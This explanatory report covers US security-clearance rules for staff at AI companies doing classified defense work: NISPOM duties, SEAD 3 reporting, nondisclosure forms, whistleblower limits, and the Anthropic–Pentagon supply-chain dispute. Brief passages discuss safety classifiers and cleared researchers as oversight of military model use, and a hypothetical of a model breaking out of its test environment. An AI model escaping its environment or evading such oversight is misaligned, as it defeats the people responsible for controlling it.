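# Obligations and Protections of Cleared Contractor Employees at AI Companies

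## How AI companies came to have staff with security clearances

A cleared contractor employee is a private company's employee whom the United States government has found eligible to see classified information. Defense and intelligence agencies have relied on such people for decades. The companies that build the most capable AI models have taken up classified work mostly since 2024, and some of their engineers and safety researchers now hold clearances. People with clearances must keep secrets and report certain events to the government. The whistleblower laws that cover cleared company staff also differ from those that cover federal employees. So someone at an AI company who sees a danger on a classified project has to work out what they may say, whom they may tell, and whether the law protects them from punishment for saying it.

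### Classification and clearance

Officials classify information when they judge that its release could harm national security. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists the three main levels: confidential, secret and top secret. Officials choose a level based on the harm they expect from a leak, with confidential for damage, secret for serious damage and top secret for exceptionally grave damage.

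Some material carries restrictions besides its classification level. Sensitive compartmented information, or SCI, is intelligence material that requires approval beyond a clearance, typically because it could reveal how an agency collected it. A special access program puts similar controls around one sensitive project, with its own list of people allowed in. Such a program can hold material that is only secret, so it is wrong to describe SCI and special access programs as levels above top secret, as people often do.

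The government clears companies and people separately. A facility clearance is the government's determination that a company may access classified information up to a given level. Despite its name, it applies to the company as an organization. The government separately approves the secure rooms where people handle classified material. A personnel clearance is a determination that a person is eligible for access. An employer can request this clearance but cannot grant it. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, oversees most cleared companies.

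Eligibility alone does not give a person access to any particular file. Whatever their clearance level, they must also have a "need to know", meaning that their job requires that specific information. *These startups are racing to make AI safe for the Pentagon* (German, 2026) gives an example from Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst: an analyst who covers Iraq should not read reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology.

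If an AI company sends an engineer to fix a model on a top secret intelligence network, the company needs a Top Secret facility clearance and the engineer needs a matching personnel clearance. If the network carries SCI, the engineer also needs approval for that. Someone then has to accept that the job requires access to the material. In an undated job notice, *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)*, OpenAI asks applicants for Top Secret eligibility, current SCI access and a current counterintelligence polygraph as separate items.

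An engineer with a concern may have no right to discuss it with a colleague who holds the same clearance but has no need to know. The same restriction may apply to discussing it with the engineer's manager or the company's chief executive.

### From partner platforms to direct agreements

Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, reached classified networks through other companies' systems. German describes a 2024 deal under which the data-analysis contractor Palantir and Amazon Web Services ran the secure software platforms and cloud services that hosted Claude. In *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024. From March 2025, the Defense Department also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national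 security customers that can analyze documents marked Top Secret, again through partners' platforms. When Anthropic announced these models in June 2025, in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, agencies were already using them, and only people working in classified environments had access.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called the company the first frontier AI developer on the government's classified networks (Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, using the Defense Department's newer name for itself). He was describing where the company's product runs, which doesn't establish that its employees held clearances. Palantir's cleared staff can install and run a model on a secret network without the people who trained it seeing any classified prompts. Claude's arrival on those networks can therefore be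 dated to November 2024, but Anthropic's first cleared employee may have been cleared at a different time.

Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) gives one sign of earlier direct contact. It states that in 2024 the company became the first frontier lab to work with the Department of Energy to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment. That statement does not establish whether Anthropic's own employees were present for the tests.

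On 14 July 2025, the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced agreements directly with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO (2025)). The companies agreed to build prototypes, and the legal form of the agreements affects which whistleblower statute applies. Much of the detail became public only after a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit produced more than 400 heavily redacted pages. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that the companies could receive briefings on the military's missions and threats, and would brief the Pentagon on their models and what those models might soon do. Their engineers and policy experts would also join tabletop exercises, in which participants act out simulated situations. Some of the briefings were to take place in classified settings,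 so the companies needed staff with clearances.

The department then moved to put the other companies' models on classified networks. It reached an agreement with OpenAI on 27 February 2026, and the company published its own account the next day. On 1 May the department signed agreements with seven companies to use their AI on classified networks. Martin names them as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup that makes open-source models. The list has no separate entry for xAI and does not include Anthropic.

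### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic is absent from the May list because of a dispute that began in the fall of 2025, when the Defense Department asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and against lethal autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it until 27 February 2026 to drop them, and it refused. That afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label officials had previously reserved for foreign adversaries and similar entities. Two formal letters dated 3 March followed, each under a different statute, which is why there are now two court decisions with opposite outcomes.

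The first statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held the designation of Anthropic under this statute unlawful in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026). She found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition and that the government had punished the company for criticizing it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. She also found that the department had kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic after labeling it a danger. One official wrote on 4 March that the two sides were "very close".

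The second statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, defines the risk more broadly, as the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate the technology. Challenges under it go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, two of the three judges upheld the exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulation. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

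On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to do so. That day, Morse predicted that it probably would, based on its record in earlier cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). So Anthropic has won against one designation but remains shut out under the other.

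Emil Michael, the department's research and engineering chief, told reporters in September that about 90 percent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of that month (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said OpenAI's and xAI's models were already in use in Maven, the Palantir system the military uses for targeting and intelligence.

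The litigation concerns what a company may say to its customer. Neither ruling settles whether the company's employees may speak, which falls under different law. But one episode in the case could affect them. Michael told the district court that an Anthropic executive, in a remark to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The administrative record leaves unclear whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities, the legality of the operation or something else, and Amodei told the department beforehand that Anthropic had no objection. The department nevertheless counted the question among its reasons for calling the company a threat. An employee might reasonably hesitate to ask a similar question through a business contact.

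### Which companies hold a facility clearance

The evidence for Anthropic is direct. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded in both orders that DCSA had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the August order listed this among the undisputed facts. In the March order, the finding rests on a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector work. He had an interest in the case, but the opposing party was the department that grants these clearances, and it had strong reason to correct a false claim. The orders don't date the grant precisely, but they place it at a time when Anthropic's usage restrictions already applied.

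Anthropic told the court on 9 March 2026, a few days after the designation, that the government had consistently provided the clearances its personnel needed for classified work, and that these "remain in place today". Their status since then is less clear. Excluding a supplier from the supply chain and withdrawing a clearance are separate decisions, so the September ruling does not establish whether Anthropic's clearances are still in place.

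OpenAI calls some of its engineers and researchers "cleared", and its hiring fits that description. The special programs manager in the notice quoted above would run security for SCI and special access programs, oversee the secure facilities and prepare them for inspection. A second undated notice, OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist*, is for someone to manage employees' clearances and briefings and keep records in several government databases, including NISS, where DCSA keeps its information on companies' facility clearances. A company does not usually hire such staff unless it has a facility clearance or expects one soon, and it would ordinarily need one for personnel to work on classified contracts in its name. The notices therefore strongly suggest that OpenAI has a facility clearance or expects one, but they show only that it has a security department or wants a bigger one, not that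 the government has granted the clearance. They also don't give a level or date for any facility clearance. The manager's job requires active Top Secret eligibility at the time of application, and the specialist's notice lists it only as a desirable qualification, but neither establishes the level of a facility clearance, because a new hire's eligibility may well come from an earlier employer.

The evidence about Google and xAI is less direct. In March 2026 Pentagon officials said that models from xAI and OpenAI had been approved for classified systems, according to OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026). That approval was for software and does not establish that xAI has a clearance. Google's 2025 agreement is a little more informative. The Intercept found that it included a plan for the company to brief the Pentagon on adversaries' AI tactics,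 in both classified and open sessions. Anyone who gives a classified briefing needs a clearance, so Google likely has cleared people for this work, but the plan does not establish how many there are, at what level, or in which part of the company.

The rules that apply to an employee depend on whether they hold their clearance through the AI company itself or through a partner such as Palantir, and on which agency is the customer. Press coverage of "classified deployments" seldom includes this information.

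### What the cleared staff do

OpenAI has said the most about its cleared staff, and it has presented them as a safeguard. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI posted on 28 February and updated on 2 March, sets three limits on the use of OpenAI's technology: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI said that, to help enforce these limits, the models would run only in the cloud, with safety systems that OpenAI controls, including classifiers (programs that flag forbidden uses), and the contract would restrict use. As a further safeguard, it said, cleared engineers would help the government on site, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop".

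"In the loop" could mean that a researcher reads flagged conversations from a classified network and can halt a use of the model, or it could mean that a researcher joins a monthly call. OpenAI wrote that these researchers would "help improve systems over time", which sounds more like the monthly call. It also wrote that having its personnel involved would give "additional assurance" against surveillance and autonomous weapons, which suggests something closer to reviewing conversations and halting uses. The post does not describe any power to stop a use or any way for a researcher to raise an alarm. When asked what happens if the government breaks the terms, OpenAI answered that it could end the contract. But it can only do that if someone with the authority to end the contract learns of the breach.

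The Intercept obtained a contract amendment dated 27 February under which OpenAI embeds engineers with the military to help government employees set up and use its system. The engineers can go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare. An engineer posted there could see how officers use the model, while a researcher in San Francisco, even one with the same clearance, might see only what the safety systems send back.

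The amendment also has a section titled "System Oversight", which might settle what the cleared researchers may do, but the government redacted all of it. The released papers for Google and xAI contain no such section. This doesn't show that only OpenAI negotiated oversight, because the release includes OpenAI's agreement for classified networks, while The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent papers from the other companies. In two of the released documents, the department asked OpenAI to minimize its model's refusals. Both parties then said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision.

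As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described it, Anthropic's arrangement gave its staff a narrower view. Anthropic supplied the model to the department or to a prime contractor, and its role in the department's testing was to respond to feedback and requests. It could not see military users' prompts or shut the model down once it was running. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. Anthropic's contract banned surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the company had no technical means of enforcing the ban. When a reporter asked Amodei, the chief executive, whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. A cleared Anthropic engineer working beside a government customer might well have known more than Amodei about some uses, though probably only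 a few.

Public discussion of AI safeguards tends to skip security staff. At OpenAI, the special programs manager handles incident reports and inspections, and OpenAI expects that person to have the authority to stop or escalate activity that would break security requirements. This is the clearest authority to stop activity in any of the published descriptions. It covers breaches of secrecy, such as a secret file on the wrong computer. It may not cover a model that picks out the wrong building as a target or sifts Americans' data in a way the contract forbids, because neither necessarily breaks a security requirement.

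OpenAI said in its March update that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement before using its services. But the manager's job includes building relationships with intelligence community customers, so the company is at least preparing for work beyond the February agreement. This matters to the staff because separate whistleblower rules apply to contractors who work for intelligence agencies.

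OpenAI has in effect asked the public to trust a classified deployment partly because people with clearances and safety training will be watching it. Suppose a researcher with a clearance concludes that officers are using the model for surveillance that the contract prohibits. The evidence is classified, the researcher's manager may lack the "need to know" required to see it, and the researcher's job depends on a clearance that the government can revoke. Can the researcher report this to someone able to act on it and keep both the job and the clearance?

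## What the security regulation requires of the company and its cleared staff

That researcher's everyday duties come mostly from a federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual. It took effect on 24 February 2021, replacing an older Defense Department manual. eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the text as it stood in July 2026. The regulation protects classified information by setting rules for how a company stores it, who may have access to it, and what the company must tell the government about leaks and people who might leak.

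The regulation applies to any "contract, license, agreement, or grant" that requires classified access, so an AI company can't avoid it by choosing a different legal form for its deal. Whistleblower coverage does depend on that form, so a researcher could have all of the security duties and still not be protected by a particular statute. In the regulation, "contractor" means the company, and the definition expressly excludes the company's employees.

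### The officials a company must have

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A government agency or an already cleared company has to sponsor it. A cleared company may not use its clearance in advertising, but it may advertise jobs that require a clearance. This helps explain why OpenAI's hiring notices reveal more about its clearance status than its announcements do.

The company must fill three positions with cleared people, whose duties are in Section 117.7 (eCFR's *Procedures*). The senior management official has ultimate authority over the facility's operations, must "remain fully informed of the facility's classified operations", and can't delegate that accountability. This official appoints a facility security officer, who runs the security measures, and an insider threat official, who runs a program to collect and report signs that someone might use their access to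 harm national security. One employee can hold both appointed positions.

The senior management official matters most to a researcher with a concern, because this person must be cleared at the facility's level and has a duty to stay "fully informed" about the classified work. An ordinary manager or even the chief executive may have no clearance. But "fully informed" could mean knowing which contracts, rooms and systems the company has, without ever seeing a model's output to a targeting officer. And if the cleared entity is a subsidiary, its senior management official may not run the parent company that trains the models.

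The company also gives DCSA a list of its other key managers, meaning anyone who holds a majority interest or can influence decisions about the company's management or classified work. DCSA can require those people to get clearances, or it can let the board formally exclude them from classified information. To exclude someone, the board affirms, in set wording, that the person will have no access and "does not occupy a position that would enable them to adversely affect" the company's practices in performing classified contracts.

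If the board has excluded a director or the head of safety, a cleared researcher can't tell that person anything classified. A safety executive who can halt a deployment could arguably "adversely affect" a classified contract, in which case the company would have to get them cleared or take that power away. DCSA may well read the regulation's phrase more narrowly.

### Foreign investors

DCSA also reviews foreign ownership, control or influence. A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence when a foreign interest has the power to decide company matters in a way that could expose classified information or damage work on a classified contract. The company discloses its foreign ties on a standard form and updates the form when those ties change materially. It must also tell DCSA when it enters talks that could reasonably lead to foreign control.

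The remedy depends on how much power the investor has. If the investor has no right to a board seat, a board resolution barring it from classified information may be enough. If it can name a director but doesn't control the company, the two sides can use a security control agreement, which puts at least one cleared American outsider on the board. An investor with effective control may have to either hand its votes to cleared Americans or accept a special security agreement, which can restrict access to top secret material.

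The agreements that involve board seats or voting rights also require a permanent board committee of cleared directors. This committee must ensure that the company promptly investigates security violations. So an AI company with a foreign investor on its board could have more directors who can hear a classified concern than a company owned entirely by Americans.

On 7 May 2026 the Defense Department proposed to extend this review to unclassified defense contracts worth more than $5 million, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). K&L Gates, another law firm, thought a final rule unlikely before late 2026 or 2027 (*Defense Contractors Face Expansion of National Security Disclosure and Mitigation Requirements*, 2026). The proposal concerns ownership and would not give clearances to a company's uncleared staff.

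### Inspections

The company must inspect its own security program at least once a year, write a report on what it found and fixed, and keep the report for DCSA's next review. The senior management official then certifies to DCSA in writing that the inspection took place, that the other key managers know the results, that the company has taken corrective action, and that management fully supports the program.

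DCSA conducts its own reviews, sometimes without notice. Since March 2022, it has also used them to check whether companies follow the employee reporting rules. But the regulation lets the agency decide how often to review a company and in how much depth, and these provisions don't require anyone to publish the results. An outsider can't tell from Part 117 how thorough a given AI company's self-inspection is.

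### Getting a clearance and keeping it

The company starts the process by deciding that an employee needs access for a classified contract. It must keep clearance requests to a minimum, and the regulation forbids using them to build "a cache of cleared employees". An AI company therefore can't clear its whole safety team just in case it needs them later. If only two alignment researchers have clearances, that may reflect the rule as much as the company's priorities.

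The employee fills in a questionnaire, the SF 86. The facility security officer may check it for completeness but may not share the answers inside the company or use them for anything else. Investigators then look into the employee's background, using one tier of investigation for confidential and secret access and another for top secret and SCI. DCSA can grant temporary eligibility during the investigation, normally for no more than a year. Before seeing anything classified, the employee must sign a nondisclosure agreement, usually the SF 312.

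Vetting continues after that, with automated checks of various records between periodic reinvestigations. DCSA may therefore learn of an arrest or an unpaid debt even if the employee doesn't report it.

The company must brief each person before they get access to classified information, covering the classification system, their reporting duties and the penalties for unauthorized disclosure. It must repeat the training every 12 months and debrief people when they leave the job or no longer need access. Everyone also takes yearly insider threat training, which must cover "indicators of insider threat behavior". The regulation leaves the list of indicators to agency guidance and the company. It requires the staff who run the insider threat program to be trained in civil liberties and privacy, which might make them slower to treat an argument about a project as a warning sign, though much depends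 on how the company teaches it.

### What cleared employees must report

Part 117 also requires contractor staff to follow Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3), which the Director of National Intelligence signed in December 2016. *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a briefing from the Director's office, sets out the duties. For contractors, the directive also covers people whose clearance applications are still pending.

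Everyone with a clearance must report:

- personal foreign travel, and close or continuing relationships with foreign nationals
- applying for foreign citizenship, or having a foreign passport
- attempts to coax, blackmail or pressure them into giving up protected information
- certain contacts with the media
- arrests, bankruptcy and debts more than 120 days overdue
- alcohol or drug treatment
- certain conduct by other cleared people

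People with Top Secret eligibility have more to report. DCSA's *SEAD 3 Industry Reporting Desktop Aid* adds foreign bank accounts, foreign property, foreign business involvement, voting in a foreign election, adopting a child who is not a U.S. citizen, marriage, living with a partner, having a foreign roommate, and financial anomalies such as a large windfall. Which list applies depends on the person's level of eligibility, so the longer list applies even to someone with Top Secret eligibility who handles only Secret files.

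Cleared staff must report only some contacts with journalists. DCSA's *32 CFR Part 117 NISPOM Rule*, a guidance page for cleared companies, repeats the directive's terms, which cover "media contacts, other than for official purposes", in which "the media seeks access to classified information" or to other information "specifically prohibited by law from disclosure". The duty applies "whether or not the contact results in an unauthorized disclosure", so a person who tells a reporter nothing must still report having been asked. ClearanceJobs' *When Talking to Reporters Becomes a Clearance Risk* (2026) explains that having a journalist as a friend does not trigger the duty.

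Sources describe this duty differently. Suppose a reporter asks about an unreleased safety evaluation that only an employment agreement keeps confidential. The directive's phrase "specifically prohibited by law" probably doesn't cover that evaluation. But elsewhere on the same page, DCSA describes the duty as covering reporters "seeking or showing interest in" protected information, and ClearanceJobs extends it to anything "not meant for public disclosure". The Department of Defense's *Implementation of Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2020) adds controlled unclassified information, meaning sensitive government material below the classified levels. That memo is for the department's own personnel and binds contractor staff only if a contract applies it. The directive's wording is the narrowest of these, and a company's security office may well train people on a wider version.

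"Media" is also a broad term, covering anyone whose main business is gathering or publishing information for the public, and anyone else who does so on national security topics. A blogger who writes about military AI counts, and the wording might also cover a researcher at a nonprofit that publishes on the subject. A cleared alignment researcher probably knows several such researchers.

ODNI requires that cleared people "shall alert agency officials" to activities of other cleared people "that may be of potential security, insider threat, or counterintelligence concern". These include "an unwillingness to comply with rules, regulations, or security requirements", unexplained wealth or excessive debt, alcohol abuse, illegal drug use, criminal conduct and misuse of government systems. Apparent mental health problems are also included if there is reason to believe they could affect the person's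 ability to protect secrets. The last item is a catch-all for "any activity that raises doubts" about whether the person should keep their eligibility.

Read literally, "an unwillingness to comply with rules" could describe an engineer who refuses on principle to run a model for a particular operation. Under DCSA's narrower guidance, employees are to report a colleague when the behavior might affect the protection of classified or legally protected information. On that reading, an engineer should be reported for talking about taking the files to a newspaper, but not for arguing in a secure room that an operation is illegal. Many real cases would be less clear, and a nervous colleague may report first and let the security office decide whether the behavior was reportable.

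### What the company passes to the government

Employees at companies overseen by DCSA usually report to the facility security officer. Section 117.8 (eCFR, *Reporting requirements*) sets out what the company must then pass on.

The company must promptly send a written report to the nearest FBI field office, and a copy to DCSA, when it learns of "actual, probable, or possible espionage, sabotage, terrorism, or subversive activities" at any of its locations. It may phone the office first. The regulation doesn't define "subversive".

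The company must report more to DCSA, including adverse information about cleared employees, which can put their clearances at risk, and suspicious attempts by anyone to get information from them. It must also report departures, refusals to sign the SF 312, changes in ownership, and signs that a prime contractor or subcontractor can't protect classified information. An AI company and a partner such as Palantir may therefore have to report on each other.

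For a suspected leak the regulation lays down a sequence:

1. On receiving a report of a violation, the company immediately begins a preliminary inquiry, which includes confirming that the information really is classified.
2. If the inquiry confirms a loss, a compromise or a suspected compromise, the company promptly sends DCSA an initial report.
3. When the investigation ends, the company sends a final report. This gives its reasons for concluding that a compromise did or did not occur, the full name and Social Security number of whoever was primarily responsible, that person's record of earlier incidents, and any discipline.

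The company must have a graduated scale of discipline for security violations and negligence. The regulation sets no penalties, and DCSA may offer examples but doesn't have to, so two AI companies could punish the same mistake quite differently. The final report must indicate whether the person deliberately disregarded the rules, was negligent, or has shown a recent or recurring pattern of carelessness. None of these categories depends on motive, so an engineer who gave a reporter classified evidence of a crime would be in the same category, deliberate disregard, as someone who sold secrets.

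Section 117.8(c)(5) makes it hard for an employee who objects to a project to leave it quietly. The company must report any employee who no longer wants access to classified information, or who no longer wants the government to process their clearance, "and the reason for that request". If a researcher tells a manager, "I won't work on this because I think they are using it to watch Americans," the company must report that reason to DCSA, which is part of the department the researcher is objecting to.

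The provision is separate from the one on adverse information, so a withdrawal is not by definition adverse information about the employee. But the text does not specify what DCSA does with the report, how much detail the company must include, or what happens if the employee gives no reason. Some employees will cite only "personal reasons." Others may want their objection on record, and the company could report even a detailed objection in the proper form, since the regulation provides for reports that contain classified information. Whether the law would then protect the employee depends on the whistleblower statutes.

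Withdrawing doesn't end the reporting duties at once, either. They attach to eligibility, which can outlast access to a particular project.

Section 117.8 has no reporting category for a government customer that breaks the law or a contract's limits on use. The closest it comes to AI safety is a paragraph on cyber incidents. A cleared defense contractor must immediately report any cyber incident on a classified system that is run by or for the company and holds Defense Department information. The regulation defines a cyber incident as actions taken through computer networks that have an actual or potentially adverse effect on a system or its data. This definition doesn't require a human attacker, so if a model broke out of its test environment on such a system, the company would seem to have to report it. The paragraph wouldn't cover the same behavior on the military's own network.

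The company also can't share classified information from one agency's contract with another agency without permission from the agency that controls the information. An AI company that found a dangerous capability during defense work would need that permission before giving the classified details to civilian officials who evaluate AI models. An individual's right to approach an Inspector General or Congress comes from other law.

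Two provisions in Part 117 look like protections. Under the first, federal agencies keep hotlines on which contractor staff can report "security irregularities and infractions" in a contract or program "without fear of reprisal", and the company must tell all its personnel about them. This provision encourages people to use company channels, and it includes no remedy for someone who suffers reprisal anyway. The second lets a contractor challenge a government classification that it thinks is improper. If the agency doesn't answer within 120 days, the contractor can appeal to an interagency panel, and the government may not punish the contractor for raising the challenge. Because "contractor" means the company, this protection doesn't cover the researcher who spotted the problem.

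### One researcher's year

Suppose an alignment researcher who is an American citizen receives Top Secret eligibility in January at a company that DCSA oversees. The project involves only Secret material.

| What happens | Reportable? | Who reports, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| January: signs the SF 312 | Routine filing | Company sends the signed form to DCSA |
| February: works daily with a French colleague | No | |
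| March: the two become close friends | Yes | Researcher to security officer, who files it with DCSA |
| April: moves in with an American partner | Yes, at Top Secret level | Same route |
| May: flies to Singapore to present a paper | Yes, before leaving | Same route |
| May: a stranger there presses for details of the Pentagon work | Yes | Same route; company also writes to the FBI if it suspects espionage |
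| June: has dinner with a journalist friend | No | |
| July: downloads leaked classified slides from a news site | Yes | Company notifies DCSA |
| August: the journalist asks what the model does on the secret network | Yes, even if the researcher won't answer | Researcher to security officer |
| September: sells company shares at a fair price | Probably not | |
| September: inherits $15,000 | Yes, at Top Secret level | Researcher to security officer, who files it with DCSA |
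| October: police arrest the researcher at a protest | Yes | Same route; company later adds the outcome |
| November: sees a cleared colleague take classified notes home | Yes | Researcher to security officer; company opens an inquiry |
| December: asks to leave classified work over how the customer uses the model | Yes | Company to DCSA, with the reason |

The Singapore trip is the entry people are most likely to get wrong. DCSA treats travel as official only if it directly supports a U.S. government contract. Presenting unclassified research doesn't, so the researcher files the trip as unofficial, even though the employer pays and the paper is part of the researcher's job. The checklist in DCSA's *SEAD 3 Job Aid* (2022) starts with the traveler's name, destinations and dates. If the plans change, the researcher has five business days after returning to report the change.

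ODNI also expects travelers to get approval in advance. But DCSA lets companies upload employees' trips in batches up to 30 days apart, so the government may not see an itinerary until the traveler is home. For most trips, any advance approval would probably have to come from the company or the government customer.

The researcher need not list the dozens of foreign scientists they will meet in Singapore, because casual contact isn't reportable. Ordinary work with foreign colleagues usually isn't either. The friendship with the French colleague becomes reportable in March, because the reporting requirement covers continuing relationships that involve "bonds of affection" or recurring exchanges of private information outside work. The researcher's report gives the colleague's name and affiliation and describes the relationship. DCSA's guidance doesn't require the researcher to ask the friend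 first.

Under Part 117, leaked information stays classified until the government formally declassifies it, even if it appears on a news site. The researcher may not realize this in July. A copy on an ordinary laptop is a spill that someone has to clean up. DCSA's guidance exempts bonuses and properly documented sales of assets at a reasonable valuation from the requirement to report windfalls of $10,000 or more. That exemption should cover an employee who sells shares back to the company, even though the sum can be very large at an AI company. The much smaller inheritance must be reported because it is a windfall above the threshold.

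### Colleagues without clearances

Uncleared colleagues on the same team have none of these personal reporting duties. They can fly to Singapore, marry, inherit money or get questions from a reporter about the military without telling the security officer, unless the company's own policies require it. They can still appear in other people's reports, as the French friend does. If they keep pressing a cleared teammate for details of the classified project, the company may have to report that as a suspicious contact.

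Companies must make every effort to keep noncitizens out of jobs that may require classified access. In rare cases, the government can grant a limited access authorization to a noncitizen with unusual skills that a contract urgently needs, if no citizen who has or could get a clearance is readily available. The authorization never covers top secret or intelligence information, or anything that the United States has not approved for release to the person's own country. The directive counts permanent residents as foreign nationals, but not Americans who also hold another citizenship.

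The citizenship requirement affects the quality of oversight as well as hiring. A cleared researcher who sees a strange output on a top secret network can't show it to a Canadian colleague, even if that colleague best understands the model's failures. The researcher could try to reproduce the problem with unclassified data, as long as the new version reveals nothing classified.

Uncleared staff can speak more freely than cleared staff, mostly because they know less. The government must generally review even unclassified details of a classified contract before the company releases them to the public. Unless the agency has specifically forbidden it, the company may announce without approval that it has the contract, the contract's general purpose, usually its value, and whether it will lead to hiring or layoffs. An uncleared engineer who posts more than that online could put the company in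 breach, and the company's lawyers would probably contact the engineer.

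## What cleared employees sign and what they may still disclose

Everyone with access to classified information signs the SF 312, a nondisclosure agreement with the United States. People who handle sensitive compartmented information (SCI) sign a second agreement, and people admitted to a special access program usually sign another. Cleared employees are also bound by their company's confidentiality terms. Signing a new agreement doesn't cancel the earlier ones.

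| Agreement | Who enforces it | How long it lasts | What it covers | Penalties | Review before publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SF 312 | The government | For life, unless the government releases the signer in writing | Classified information at every level, and information awaiting a classification decision | Loss of clearance and often the job; a court order; loss of money earned by disclosing classified information | No general duty, but the signer must ask when unsure |
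| SCI agreement (Form 4414) | The government | For life, on the same terms | SCI and writing that describes or derives from it | As for the SF 312, plus profits from unreviewed writing | Yes |
| Special access agreement (DD 2836) | The government | For life, on the same terms | Information from the program | Much the same as for SCI | Yes, for writing that touches on the program |
| Company agreement | The company | As the contract provides, often past the end of the job | Business secrets such as unreleased models | Dismissal or a lawsuit | Depends on the company |

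A person who leaks information can also face up to ten years in prison under the most commonly charged section of the Espionage Act, whether or not they signed anything.

### The SF 312, clause by clause

Except in an emergency, nobody may see classified information before signing the SF 312, a nondisclosure agreement. eCFR's *Standard Forms*, the rule behind the form, lets a company representative, such as someone from the company's security office, witness the signature and accept the form for the United States. The agreement is still with the government, so the company can't soften the terms or release the signer. The government keeps the signed form for 50 years in case it needs to enforce the agreement.

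The form's main paragraphs run in this order:

1. The signer accepts the obligations in exchange for access. Classified information includes unmarked documents and spoken remarks, as well as material on which a classification decision is pending.
2. The signer confirms having had a security briefing, which includes how to check whether another person has approval to receive something.
3. The signer promises never to disclose classified information without first verifying that the recipient has government authorization, or getting written permission from the responsible agency.
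4. The signer acknowledges that a breach can cost them their clearance and position, and that a disclosure may be a crime.
5. The signer gives the government any money that comes from disclosing classified information in breach of the agreement.
6. The government may ask a court to block a disclosure.
7. Classified material stays under the government's control, and the signer must return it on demand or when the job ends.
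8. The obligations continue after access ends, unless the government releases the signer in writing.
9. If a court strikes down one provision, the others stand.

The remaining paragraphs preserve whistleblower rights and record that the signer has read the form and had a chance to read the laws it cites.

Paragraph 3 also requires signers to ask when they are unsure whether information is classified. Just Security's *The New Intelligence Community Directive on Prepublication Review* quotes the wording, under which a signer is "required to confirm from an authorized official that the information is unclassified" before disclosing it. The form sets no deadline for the official's answer, so a researcher with an urgent concern could still be waiting a month after asking. Asking also reveals to the official, and probably to the company, what the researcher is thinking of disclosing.

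The whistleblower statement in these agreements comes from the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* explains that the same statement must appear in the SF 312, Form 4414 and any other government nondisclosure agreement. Under this statement, the agreement's terms do not "supersede, conflict with, or otherwise alter" existing rights and duties. These include the rules on communications to Congress, reports to an Inspector General and "any other whistleblower protection", but also the existing law on classified information.

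This statement stops the government from using the SF 312 to take away a right the signer already has, but it doesn't create any new right. The rule behind the form names only the statute that protects federal employees, then adds "any other laws of the United States". A contractor's employee has to rely on that phrase, and is protected only as far as some other statute protects contractor staff.

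### Writing that the government must see first

Someone who has signed only the SF 312 has no general duty to send drafts to the government, but Form 4414 does impose one. Just Security quotes the form as requiring the signer to submit any writing, "including a work of fiction", that contains or purports to contain SCI, that describes activities that produce or relate to SCI, or that the signer has reason to believe derives from SCI.

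The special access form follows the SCI form closely. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Indoctrination Agreement* (2000) covers information from "acquisition, intelligence, or operations and support activities", including information still awaiting a classification decision. The Department still lists the December 2000 edition as current. That edition predates the 2012 law, so its printed text was not written to meet that law, though an agency can give signers the newer whistleblower statement separately.

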